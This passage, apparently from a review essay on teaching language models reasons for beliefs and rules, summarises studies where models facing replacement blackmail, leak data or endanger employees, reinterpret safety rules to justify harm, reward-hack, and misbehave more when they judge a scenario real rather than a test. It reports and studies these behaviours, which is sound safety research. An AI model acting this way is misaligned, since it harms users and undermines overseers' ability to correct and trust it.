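Que, Shi and colleagues (2026) were more selective in *REER-PT*. Their procedure looks for sentences that are hard to predict but that a model judges to follow from the earlier text. A model then writes an explanation, usually 500 to 1,000 words long, and revises it piece by piece. The procedure keeps the explanation only if it makes the original continuation easier to predict without giving it away. Que and colleagues trained two models with 680 million parameters, one on the original corpus and one on the same corpus with explanations added. The second scored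 at most 2.07 percentage points higher on several benchmarks.

The selection step skips sentences that depend on outside facts, because nothing earlier in the document could explain them. A writer's financial interest is usually such a fact, so this method would tend to skip the sentences that only that interest could explain.

### Rewarding useful thoughts during pretraining

A model can also invent its own thoughts and receive a reward when they turn out to be useful. In the method of *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model reasons before it guesses the next token of an ordinary text, and gets a reward only if the guess is right. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, give partial credit as well. They reward a thought c by

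r(c) = log p(next token | earlier text, c) − log p̄(next token | earlier text),

where p̄ comes from a slightly older, averaged copy of the model that does not see the thought. A thought that raises the probability of the correct token from 10% to 20% therefore earns something, even though the model would probably still have guessed wrong. Nobody has to write an answer key, because the text itself contains the next token.

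Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied this to Qwen3-1.7B, and its average score on mathematics and science benchmarks rose from 30.3 to 36.0. Ordinary training on the same text raised it only to 30.9. In a separate comparison using the same amount of computing, their method scored 42.9 and *Reinforcement Pre-Training*'s method 35.7. The gain was much larger for a model with 12 billion parameters, from 42.8 to 61.3, but most of this advantage disappeared after both versions went through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The final scores were 68.1 with the method and 65.3 without it.

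Tan and colleagues combined inserted thoughts with rewards. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, first added thoughts to web text for Llama-3-8B to imitate. Llama then wrote its own thoughts and continuations, and GPT-OSS-120B rewarded it when a continuation matched the original closely enough. After a final stage of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, Llama averaged 38% on five benchmarks. It averaged 16% when the earlier training used raw text instead, and 12% when that training was skipped.

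Qwen3-8B, which started out stronger, hardly benefited. Before any final stage, the average of the five scores Tan and colleagues list for it rose from 59.0% to 59.5%. (The averages printed in the paper, 35.7% and 36.6%, don't match those scores.) Llama's large gain may therefore partly reflect how little reasoning it had learned before.

### A useful thought need not be the writer's

All these methods favour thoughts that help to predict the text, even if the writer never had them. The thought in the ulcer passage is a good argument for testing and treating patients. But the antibiotic seller could have printed the same passage in his brochure because he wanted to sell antibiotics, and the thought would have helped to predict his last sentence just as well.

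The weights that Ruan and colleagues use could favour the wrong explanation even if a model proposed the right one. Suppose the model proposes two thoughts behind the seller's recommendation equally often: "the trial supports this" and "this will increase my sales". If p(Z) is 3% and p(X|Z) is 2% for the first, and 0.1% and 3% for the second, the products are 0.0006 and 0.00003. The procedure would then choose the thought about the trial roughly 95% of the time, although the thought about sales predicts the text better.

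It loses because p(Z) comes from a model that has learned what people write, and people seldom write that they are recommending something to increase their sales. The writers' reluctance to admit an interest therefore affects the method meant to fill in what they left out. Choosing among more proposals would not correct this, because it only brings the choice closer to the model's estimate of what the writer was thinking.

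Rewarding a model for thoughts that improve its predictions has the same problem. In the earlier example of writers who repeat a refuted claim, a motive and a habit both led to a forecast of 82%, so a thought about either would earn the same reward.

*ThoughtTrace* (2026) directly tested how well models reconstruct people's reasons. Users of AI assistants had recorded why they sent each message and how they reacted to the replies, and GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 tried to infer both from the conversation. Another model scored the similarity from 1 to 5, where 2 means minimal overlap and 3 partial overlap. The average was 2.93 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions. According to the paper, the scores were low because several plausible reasons fit the same conversation, and the right one often depends on circumstances the user didn't mention.

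Reconstructed thoughts may also be too tidy. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compares steps a model wrote with what students said while working through problems in a tutoring program. Its subtitle describes the models as "overly coherent, verbose, and confident".

This hardly matters for solving problems. The argument about relapses is sound whoever thought of it, and a model that learns to argue this way can do the same for another disease. The justification is enough for that, but someone who wants to know why the seller recommends antibiotics needs the cause. A model trained on millions of reconstructed thoughts might even become worse at finding the cause, because it would have seen a respectable argument before nearly every recommendation.

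### Letting a model find its own route

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks does not require anyone's original thoughts. In the final stage of Tan and colleagues' training, for example, a program checked the model's answers to math questions with whole-number solutions.

Suppose a model attempts a problem 16 times and succeeds once. A common method scores each attempt by its reward minus the average reward of the group. The successful attempt gets 1 − 1/16 ≈ 0.94 and each failure gets about −0.06, so training makes the model more likely to repeat the approach that worked. If all 16 attempts fail, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

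A model must therefore already succeed occasionally before this kind of training can help, and so far models have acquired most of that initial ability from text. Llama's results fit this explanation. The final stage raised its average only from 5% to 12% after ordinary pretraining, while the version with the full intermediate training reached 38%.

Mathematics is a good test of whether a model can learn reasoning that writers leave out, because published proofs usually omit the search that led to them. If Richardson and colleagues are right about the "process gap", a model trained only on finished proofs should not learn how to find new ones.

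But a model can learn to prove theorems without a record of how people found their proofs, if a program can check its attempts. The model searches for proofs itself and learns from its successes and failures. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used reinforcement learning to find proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. In 2024 it solved three of that year's six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and newer models that learned from checkable tasks now solve research-level problems.

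In fields where answers can be checked, then, a model can acquire a skill even though the texts omit most of the process behind it. The model may reach a proof by a different route than a mathematician would, but that doesn't affect whether the proof is valid. The check does have to be strict enough, because a program that checks only the final number also rewards lucky guesses and bad arguments that happen to reach the right answer. Lean, by contrast, rejects a proof with a gap.

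### The lack of an answer key for motives

To teach a model why people believe things in the same way, developers would need something to check its explanations against, but no program can look up why the seller wrote his brochure. *HumanLM* (2026) trains a model to state a user's beliefs and goals, and a second model scores how consistent these are with what the user wrote. Both the treatment studies and the profits are consistent with the brochure, so this score could not show which was the seller's reason for writing it.

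*MIMESIS* (2026) acknowledges that matching a user's wording may not capture the motivation behind it, so its models train on the self-reported reasons from *ThoughtTrace*. This is an improvement because the reasons come from the people who sent the messages. But a model trained on the reasons that Nisbett and Wilson's students gave would not have learned that the word pairs influenced their answers.

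Changes of belief are easier to check than motives. Developers could reward a model for predicting how the participants in Pohl and colleagues' study rated a statement after reading the arguments, but this might well improve its predictions without teaching it what caused the ratings. Experiments in which researchers control the cause could provide correct answers to check the model's explanations against. However, there are far fewer such experiments than mathematics problems, and most show what influenced a group of people rather than any particular person in it.

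## Training models on the reasons for rules and preferences

Researchers who write a model's training data know which reasons it contains, so they can keep the conclusions the same, change or remove the reasons, and check whether the trained model behaves differently. Most of these experiments use preferences and rules of conduct instead of factual beliefs, because the researchers want models to behave well in situations that the training examples don't cover.

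### The same preferences for two different reasons

Someone who prefers cream cheese to Brie may like cheap food, American food, or just cream cheese. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used this ambiguity to test whether reasons affect what a model learns. They wrote two versions of a model spec, a developer's description of how its model should behave. Both versions contained the same cheese preferences, but one explained them by a liking for affordable, easy-to-get things and the other by a liking for things associated with American culture.

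Li and colleagues had a model turn each version into a varied set of synthetic documents, and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, which contained statements such as "I prefer cream cheese over Brie". The copy trained on the affordability documents then preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The copy trained on the American documents endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

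Bayes' rule shows why the conversations alone could not have produced this difference. Let c be the cheese conversations, A a liking for affordable things and U a liking for American ones. Then

p(A|c) / p(U|c) = p(A) / p(U) × p(c|A) / p(c|U).

Both values lead to the same cheese preferences, so the last fraction is 1, and adding more conversations doesn't change the odds. Fine-tuning doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule, but the model can't learn a distinction from examples that don't contain it. The documents change the odds before training on the conversations starts, so Li and colleagues could determine which value the model learned by including the reason in the documents.

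The cheese conversations still had an effect. Copies trained on the documents but not the conversations showed the values less strongly. A plausible explanation is that the documents taught the model what an assistant with these values is like, and the conversations taught it to answer as that assistant.

The reasons a model learns could also affect its medical advice. Suppose two models have learned to recommend antibiotics for ulcers, one because trials show that killing the bacteria that cause many ulcers prevents relapse, and the other because antibiotics are profitable. Both would recommend antibiotics to an infected patient. But if the patient had no infection and aspirin had caused the ulcer, only the model that had learned the profit motive would probably still recommend them.

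The cheese experiment shows that the reasons in the training data affected what the models learned, but not that the models' preferences are based on those reasons. Testing that would require training the affordability model on reports that cream cheese had become expensive and seeing whether it switched to Brie.

Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained models on preferences without documents explaining them. Terry trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name teams from coastal US states when asked for its favourite, and another to name teams from the American South, using about 100 one-line answers for each. Terry predicted that the coastal model would become more liberal and the southern model more conservative, as people might expect from the politics of those regions.

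Terry asked both models to rate their agreement with nine political positions from 0 to 9, and their answers were more similar to each other than to the original model's. Both became more supportive of the right to bear arms, which conservatives tend to favour, but also supported abortion. When Terry asked them to explain their most unusual ratings, they sometimes contradicted themselves or wrote nonsense. For example, the southern model rated its support for gay marriage at 1, then defended marriage equality as a human right.

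Terry suggests that the models may mainly have learned to express opinions, since the original model usually denied having any. They may also have become less coherent. Either way, training on sports preferences did not give the models the political outlook that Terry expected. This fits the idea that conclusions without reasons don't determine what a model learns. But Terry and Li and colleagues used different models and tests, so their results may differ for other reasons. For a direct comparison, researchers could add documents to Terry's experiment that explain the team preferences by politics in one version and by geography in another.

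### Explanations compared with more rules

Li and colleagues also used their method to prevent harmful behaviour. In their test, a model working as a company's email agent reads messages indicating that the company may replace it. It can then prevent this, for example by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The spec for this experiment explained how fear of termination can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that good ends justify harmful means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Each fine-tuning conversation was a single question and answer, so the training data looked very different from the test.

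Training on the documents and then on the conversations reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. When Li and colleagues skipped the documents and trained on conversations that included a chain of thought, the rates fell to 48% and 14%.

With enough data, however, conversations with reasoning worked about as well alone as with the documents. Li and colleagues varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000, and at the upper end Qwen3-32B took almost no harmful actions with or without the documents. Both methods had reached the limit of what the test could measure, so a harder test might show a difference. The result suggests that adding the documents may reduce the number of conversations needed (to about a tenth for this model) but not teach the model anything it couldn't learn from conversations alone.

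*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) retested the published versions of Qwen3-32B in two scenarios and also found an uneven gain. The average rate of harmful actions was 12.3% without the documents and 4.3% with them. All of the improvement came from the scenario about leaking data, where the rate fell from 20.0% to zero. In the scenario about murder, it rose from 4.7% to 8.7%. Both versions also did worse than the original model on graduate-level science questions. The original answers about 70% correctly, the version without the documents 46.0%, and the version with them 56.6%. De la Fuente and Conmy blame much of this loss on fine-tuning with text that another model wrote. When they mixed in Qwen's own answers to unrelated questions from the start, the score recovered to about 69%.

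These safety results don't show whether explanations matter more than detail, because a spec with explanations also contains more text. So Li and colleagues wrote three more specs with the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second added the values and motives behind each rule, and the third added more specific rules instead. The second and third specs were the same length, and the researchers used the same amount of training data for all three.

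Both additions reduced harmful behaviour. They differed more in how often models reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful action, which Li and colleagues call policy misuse.

| Contents of the spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules | 20% | 6% |
| Five rules with more specific rules | 12% | 2% |
| Five rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

It makes sense that explanations would help here. A model that has learned only to protect company data could treat that rule as a reason to lock out people who want to replace the model. Locking them out is harder to justify if the model has also learned that the rule exists to protect people from misuse of their data. But more specific rules also helped, so some of the benefit of a longer spec doesn't depend on explanations.

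### Good conduct with and without ethical reasoning

Anthropic reports a larger contrast from its own Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in three fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant that had a similar opportunity to misbehave and didn't take it. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.

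Kutasov and colleagues then produced new examples by giving the model additional instructions, such as to acknowledge uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted these instructions before training and again kept only responses in which the model behaved well. The new responses discussed ethics and values more, and training on them reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. The amount of data doesn't explain the improvement, because the results were similar when they limited each dataset to 8,000 examples.

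In their most efficient dataset, the user rather than the assistant faces a dilemma, such as whether to get around someone's oversight to achieve a reasonable goal, and the assistant gives advice.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Approximate size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None of these datasets | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar situations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good conduct with more ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
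| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users about dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

Training on the advice dataset worked as well as training on a dataset 28 times its size. The model trained on the advice dataset also did better on a broader set of tests for misaligned behaviour. The broader tests matter because a model that has practised resisting blackmail may have learned only to recognise situations that resemble the blackmail test.

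Kutasov and colleagues summarise the lesson as "the reasons matter more than the actions". By reasons they mean the explanation the assistant gives the user, because they had switched off the model's separate chain of thought for these datasets. That explanation may not have caused the conduct in the example. Their contrast is also weakened because the extra instructions changed more than the amount of reasoning. An assistant told to be transparent and defer to humans may write more cautious responses throughout, and a model trained on them could learn that caution without learning why it is appropriate.

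The way Kutasov and colleagues made the advice dataset points to the same problem. A model drafted each response under an instruction to follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. The model then reread the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit it better. When they skipped the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no training on dilemmas. The drafts were also advice about ethical problems, so they presumably contained reasons too. The improvements from rewriting, whatever they were, mattered far more than whether a response contained any reasons.

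Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters also helped, reducing blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment. The stories include the characters' thoughts, so they can present motives as well as conduct. Models that could recall more of the constitution generally behaved better in the blackmail test. But the trained models gave different answers when Kutasov and colleagues asked what Claude thinks than when they asked "What do you think?" A model that can report Claude's values has not necessarily adopted them.

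All these results come from a company that studied its own models with its own data, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that other developers may not be able to reproduce them. They also say they don't fully understand why some of the methods work. The experiments are good evidence that this training changed Claude's behaviour, but weaker evidence about which part of the training was responsible.

### Whether reasons, detail or quality explains the gains

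De la Fuente and Conmy tested whether a model applies a behavior more widely when its training data states that behavior explicitly. They used small models, where they could run many versions of the experiment. They trained Qwen3-4B on 150 mathematics problems whose solutions ended with the answer in a box. The model then boxed its answers to 10.3% of other questions, such as requests for gift ideas. When they began every training solution with the sentence "I always put my final answer in [a box]", the rate rose to 94.5%.

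De la Fuente and Conmy present this as a minimal version of training on reasons, but the sentence gives no reason for boxing an answer. It only states that the habit isn't limited to mathematics. The model may also have learned to write the sentence and then follow it. When they replaced it with "This is one question from a larger set of problems", which has nothing to do with boxes, the model still boxed 62.5% of its answers to other questions. Other neutral sentences produced rates between 21.5% and 44.5%. They can't explain this, but it shows that adding text to an example can change what a model learns even if the text contains no reason.

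Their experiment on animal welfare comes closer to varying the reason alone. GPT-4.1 wrote 2,500 responses to practical questions and revised them to bring out the animals' interests. It then replaced those considerations with others while keeping the advice. For example, when the question is whether to kill a harmless spider or move it outside, both versions recommend moving it, one because spiders may have experiences that matter morally and the other because it avoids a mess. Qwen3.5-4B expressed more concern for animals on new questions after training on the responses that cited animals' interests than after training on those with the substitute reasons.

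The advice was the same and the responses were about equally detailed, so the difference must come from the reasons or how GPT-4.1 worded them. But the score measured how much concern for animals a response expressed, and only one set of training responses expressed much of it. The model could have scored well by repeating familiar remarks about suffering. A better test would use cases where kindness and convenience lead to different advice, such as an animal that is easier to kill than to move, and score what the model recommends.

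De la Fuente and Conmy also found that the effect of training depends on which model writes the responses. They had GPT-4.1 and Qwen each revise the same set of responses, under the same kind of instruction, to emphasise the animals' interests. Training on GPT-4.1's revisions produced more concern for animals than training on Qwen's, although both versions contained the same sort of reasons. This supports the suspicion that the quality or style of the writing explains part of what Kutasov and colleagues found.

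Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, compared different motives for the same rules more directly. They trained copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions, each with rules to avoid harm, be honest, never cheat on an evaluation, favour America and prefer certain cheeses. The first constitution gave no motive for the rules. The second said the model must follow them because they are in its constitution. The third derived the other rules from the rule to favour America. For example, it said the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI.

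The models learned these motives well enough to repeat them. When asked to explain a choice, the model with the American motive cited benefits to America, and the model with the assigned rules cited its constitution. But the motives had little effect on the models' results on tests of harmful conduct, honesty and ability. The model with the American motive took harmful actions about as often as the original gpt-oss-20b, while the other two took them somewhat more often. Khursheed and colleagues trained only one model on each constitution, so this small difference could be due to chance.

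This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that explanations help, but the two experiments used very different explanations. America's reputation is an odd reason to refuse to help someone make a weapon, and it doesn't help a model decide whether a particular request is harmful. Li and colleagues gave each rule its own explanation. Khursheed and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward their models for following the constitution on many questions. If the examples and rewards already teach a model how to behave, a reason adds little. That would also fit Li and colleagues' experiment, in which conversations with reasoning caught up.

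The evidence that reasons themselves matter is therefore strongest where the examples fit several motives and the test can distinguish between them, as with the cheeses. The quality of the responses explains the large reductions in harmful behaviour at least as well as the reasons do, and detail probably contributes too. To separate these effects, researchers would need the same writer to produce good and bad explanations of the same length for the same conduct, along with equally long responses that add only practical detail. Other people would also need to rate the quality of each set before training.

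### When examples contradict the documents

In the cheese experiment, every example was consistent with the reason in the documents, but real training data contain mistakes and exceptions. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such mistakes and exceptions on models with up to 110 billion parameters. In the paper's invented world, an AI dispatcher assigns ships' crews to trading runs. One set of documents describes dispatchers who follow a charter for sharing work fairly, and another describes dispatchers who maximise profit.

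Baines and colleagues fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model trained on the profit documents chose the more profitable crew 92% of the time. This repeats the cheese result at a larger scale. But when they replaced 164 of the assignments (2%) with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

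This is less surprising than the percentage makes it sound. The other 98% of the assignments fit both motives equally well, so the 164 contain all the evidence that the assignments provide about which motive should win. If each were only 10% more likely under the profit motive, together they would multiply the odds in its favour by

1.1¹⁶⁴ ≈ 6 million.

A person who read the charter and then watched the dispatcher might also conclude that the dispatcher cared about profit. This is a problem for developers because a few bad examples can have this effect when they are the only informative ones.

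The retrained model still knew the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before, so a developer who asked about its values would not have noticed the change. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a model that had learned the charter often applied some of its rules in the chain of thought, occasionally quoting the charter word for word, but then chose the cheaper crew. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had forgotten other rules or was ignoring them.

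Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents can teach rules that no fine-tuning example demonstrates. The fine-tuning examples covered only five of the charter's seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time when trained with the charter documents, compared with 19% without them. But some documents contained worked examples of those two clauses, and the improvement shrank when general descriptions replaced them, so the documents may have helped partly by providing demonstrations. Most of these results come from a single training run in one artificial setting, and Baines and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have better methods.

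Documents may also fail to replace an association that a model already has. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) examines an association involving reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how training scores answers. Models that learn to do this can start to misbehave in unrelated ways. Jose and Stastny trained models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, and the models then described it favourably. But they still became broadly misaligned once they had learned to exploit flawed tasks. Presenting the hacking as acceptable during the reward training itself prevented this. Similarly, Slocum and colleagues' models gave up implanted claims more easily when the claims contradicted basic knowledge of the world.

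Later training can weaken what a model has learned even if nothing in it contradicts those lessons. De la Fuente and Conmy kept training the published versions of Li and colleagues' model on harmless, unrelated conversations. At the worst point, the version trained without the documents had lost 88% of its improvement in behaviour, while the version trained with them had lost 39%. They ran this only once for each version, but the result suggests the documents made the improvement last longer.

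Khursheed and colleagues applied much stronger pressure by using reinforcement learning to reward their models for answering harmful requests phrased as mathematics problems. After 60 rounds of training, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests, up from 8%, compared with 60% for the models trained on constitutions. By 120 rounds, the constitution-trained models gave harmful answers almost as often as the original. The motive in the constitution made no consistent difference. A model whose constitution lacked the rule against harm took about as long to change as the others, so neither that rule nor the reason for it can explain the delay.

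The constitution did affect how the models reasoned. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the trained models argued that their rules didn't cover the request, in one case because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model, given the same rewards, did so before only 34% of its harmful answers. This resembles Kunda's account of motivated reasoning in people. A model may need such an argument only if it has learned a rule that forbids the answer. Li and colleagues had found that explanations make such arguments rarer, but here the arguments were equally common whatever motive the constitution gave.

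### Whether rewards can teach a norm

Khursheed and colleagues rewarded bad conduct on purpose, but *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė et al., 2026) argues that ordinary reward training can favour such conduct by accident, and cannot teach a norm at all. Its example is an agent that negotiates a deal by email and must not disclose private messages. A person who accepts this norm doesn't weigh the value of the deal against the downsides of disclosure, because the deal doesn't count as a reason to disclose. But a reward can only penalise disclosure, and a large enough gain can outweigh any penalty.

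Training also penalises disclosure only when somebody notices it. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 deals in training, and in 20 of them it can succeed only by disclosing a message, and nobody would notice the disclosure. An agent that discloses messages only when nobody will notice earns 20 more rewards than one that never discloses any, and it receives no penalty. Training therefore favours the dishonest agent, and more strongly if developers increase the reward for success.

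Baum and colleagues argue that even if developers give a model the reasons for a norm, reward training can't favour a model that follows it for the right reason. A model that accepts a written rule and one that follows it only when that is to its advantage earn the same reward wherever a violation would be noticed. Baum and colleagues accept that fine-tuning on explanatory documents doesn't reduce a norm to a penalty that the model weighs against the gains from breaking it, because this training doesn't penalise violations. But they object that the documents contain no information about unnoticed conduct either.

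Contrary to that objection, stories can contain information about unnoticed conduct. A story can describe a character who keeps a secret although nobody would ever find out, and can include the character's reasons, although a model trained on it may not act the same way. Baum and colleagues' larger claim, that reward training "cannot" instil norms, has the same gap as the argument about hidden causes, because a model may still have learned the better motive. They concede that something like a norm could arise inside a network, but point out that nothing in the reward selects for it. Their argument is stronger where unnoticed violations earn more reward, because the reward then selects against the norm.

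They raise the same doubt about Anthropic's success in the blackmail test, on which recent Claude models score zero. A model might behave well because it suspects a test. In an earlier experiment they cite, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in 55.1% of runs when it concluded that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% when it concluded that it was a test. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pretraining predated the publication of the blackmail scenario, so those models could not have recognised it from a description, though they could still have found it contrived.

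Baum and colleagues would rather remove a model's option to violate the most important norms than rely on its reasons for following them. For example, if an email agent cannot forward a private message without someone's approval, it will not forward one on its own to close a deal, whatever it has learned about why it shouldn't.
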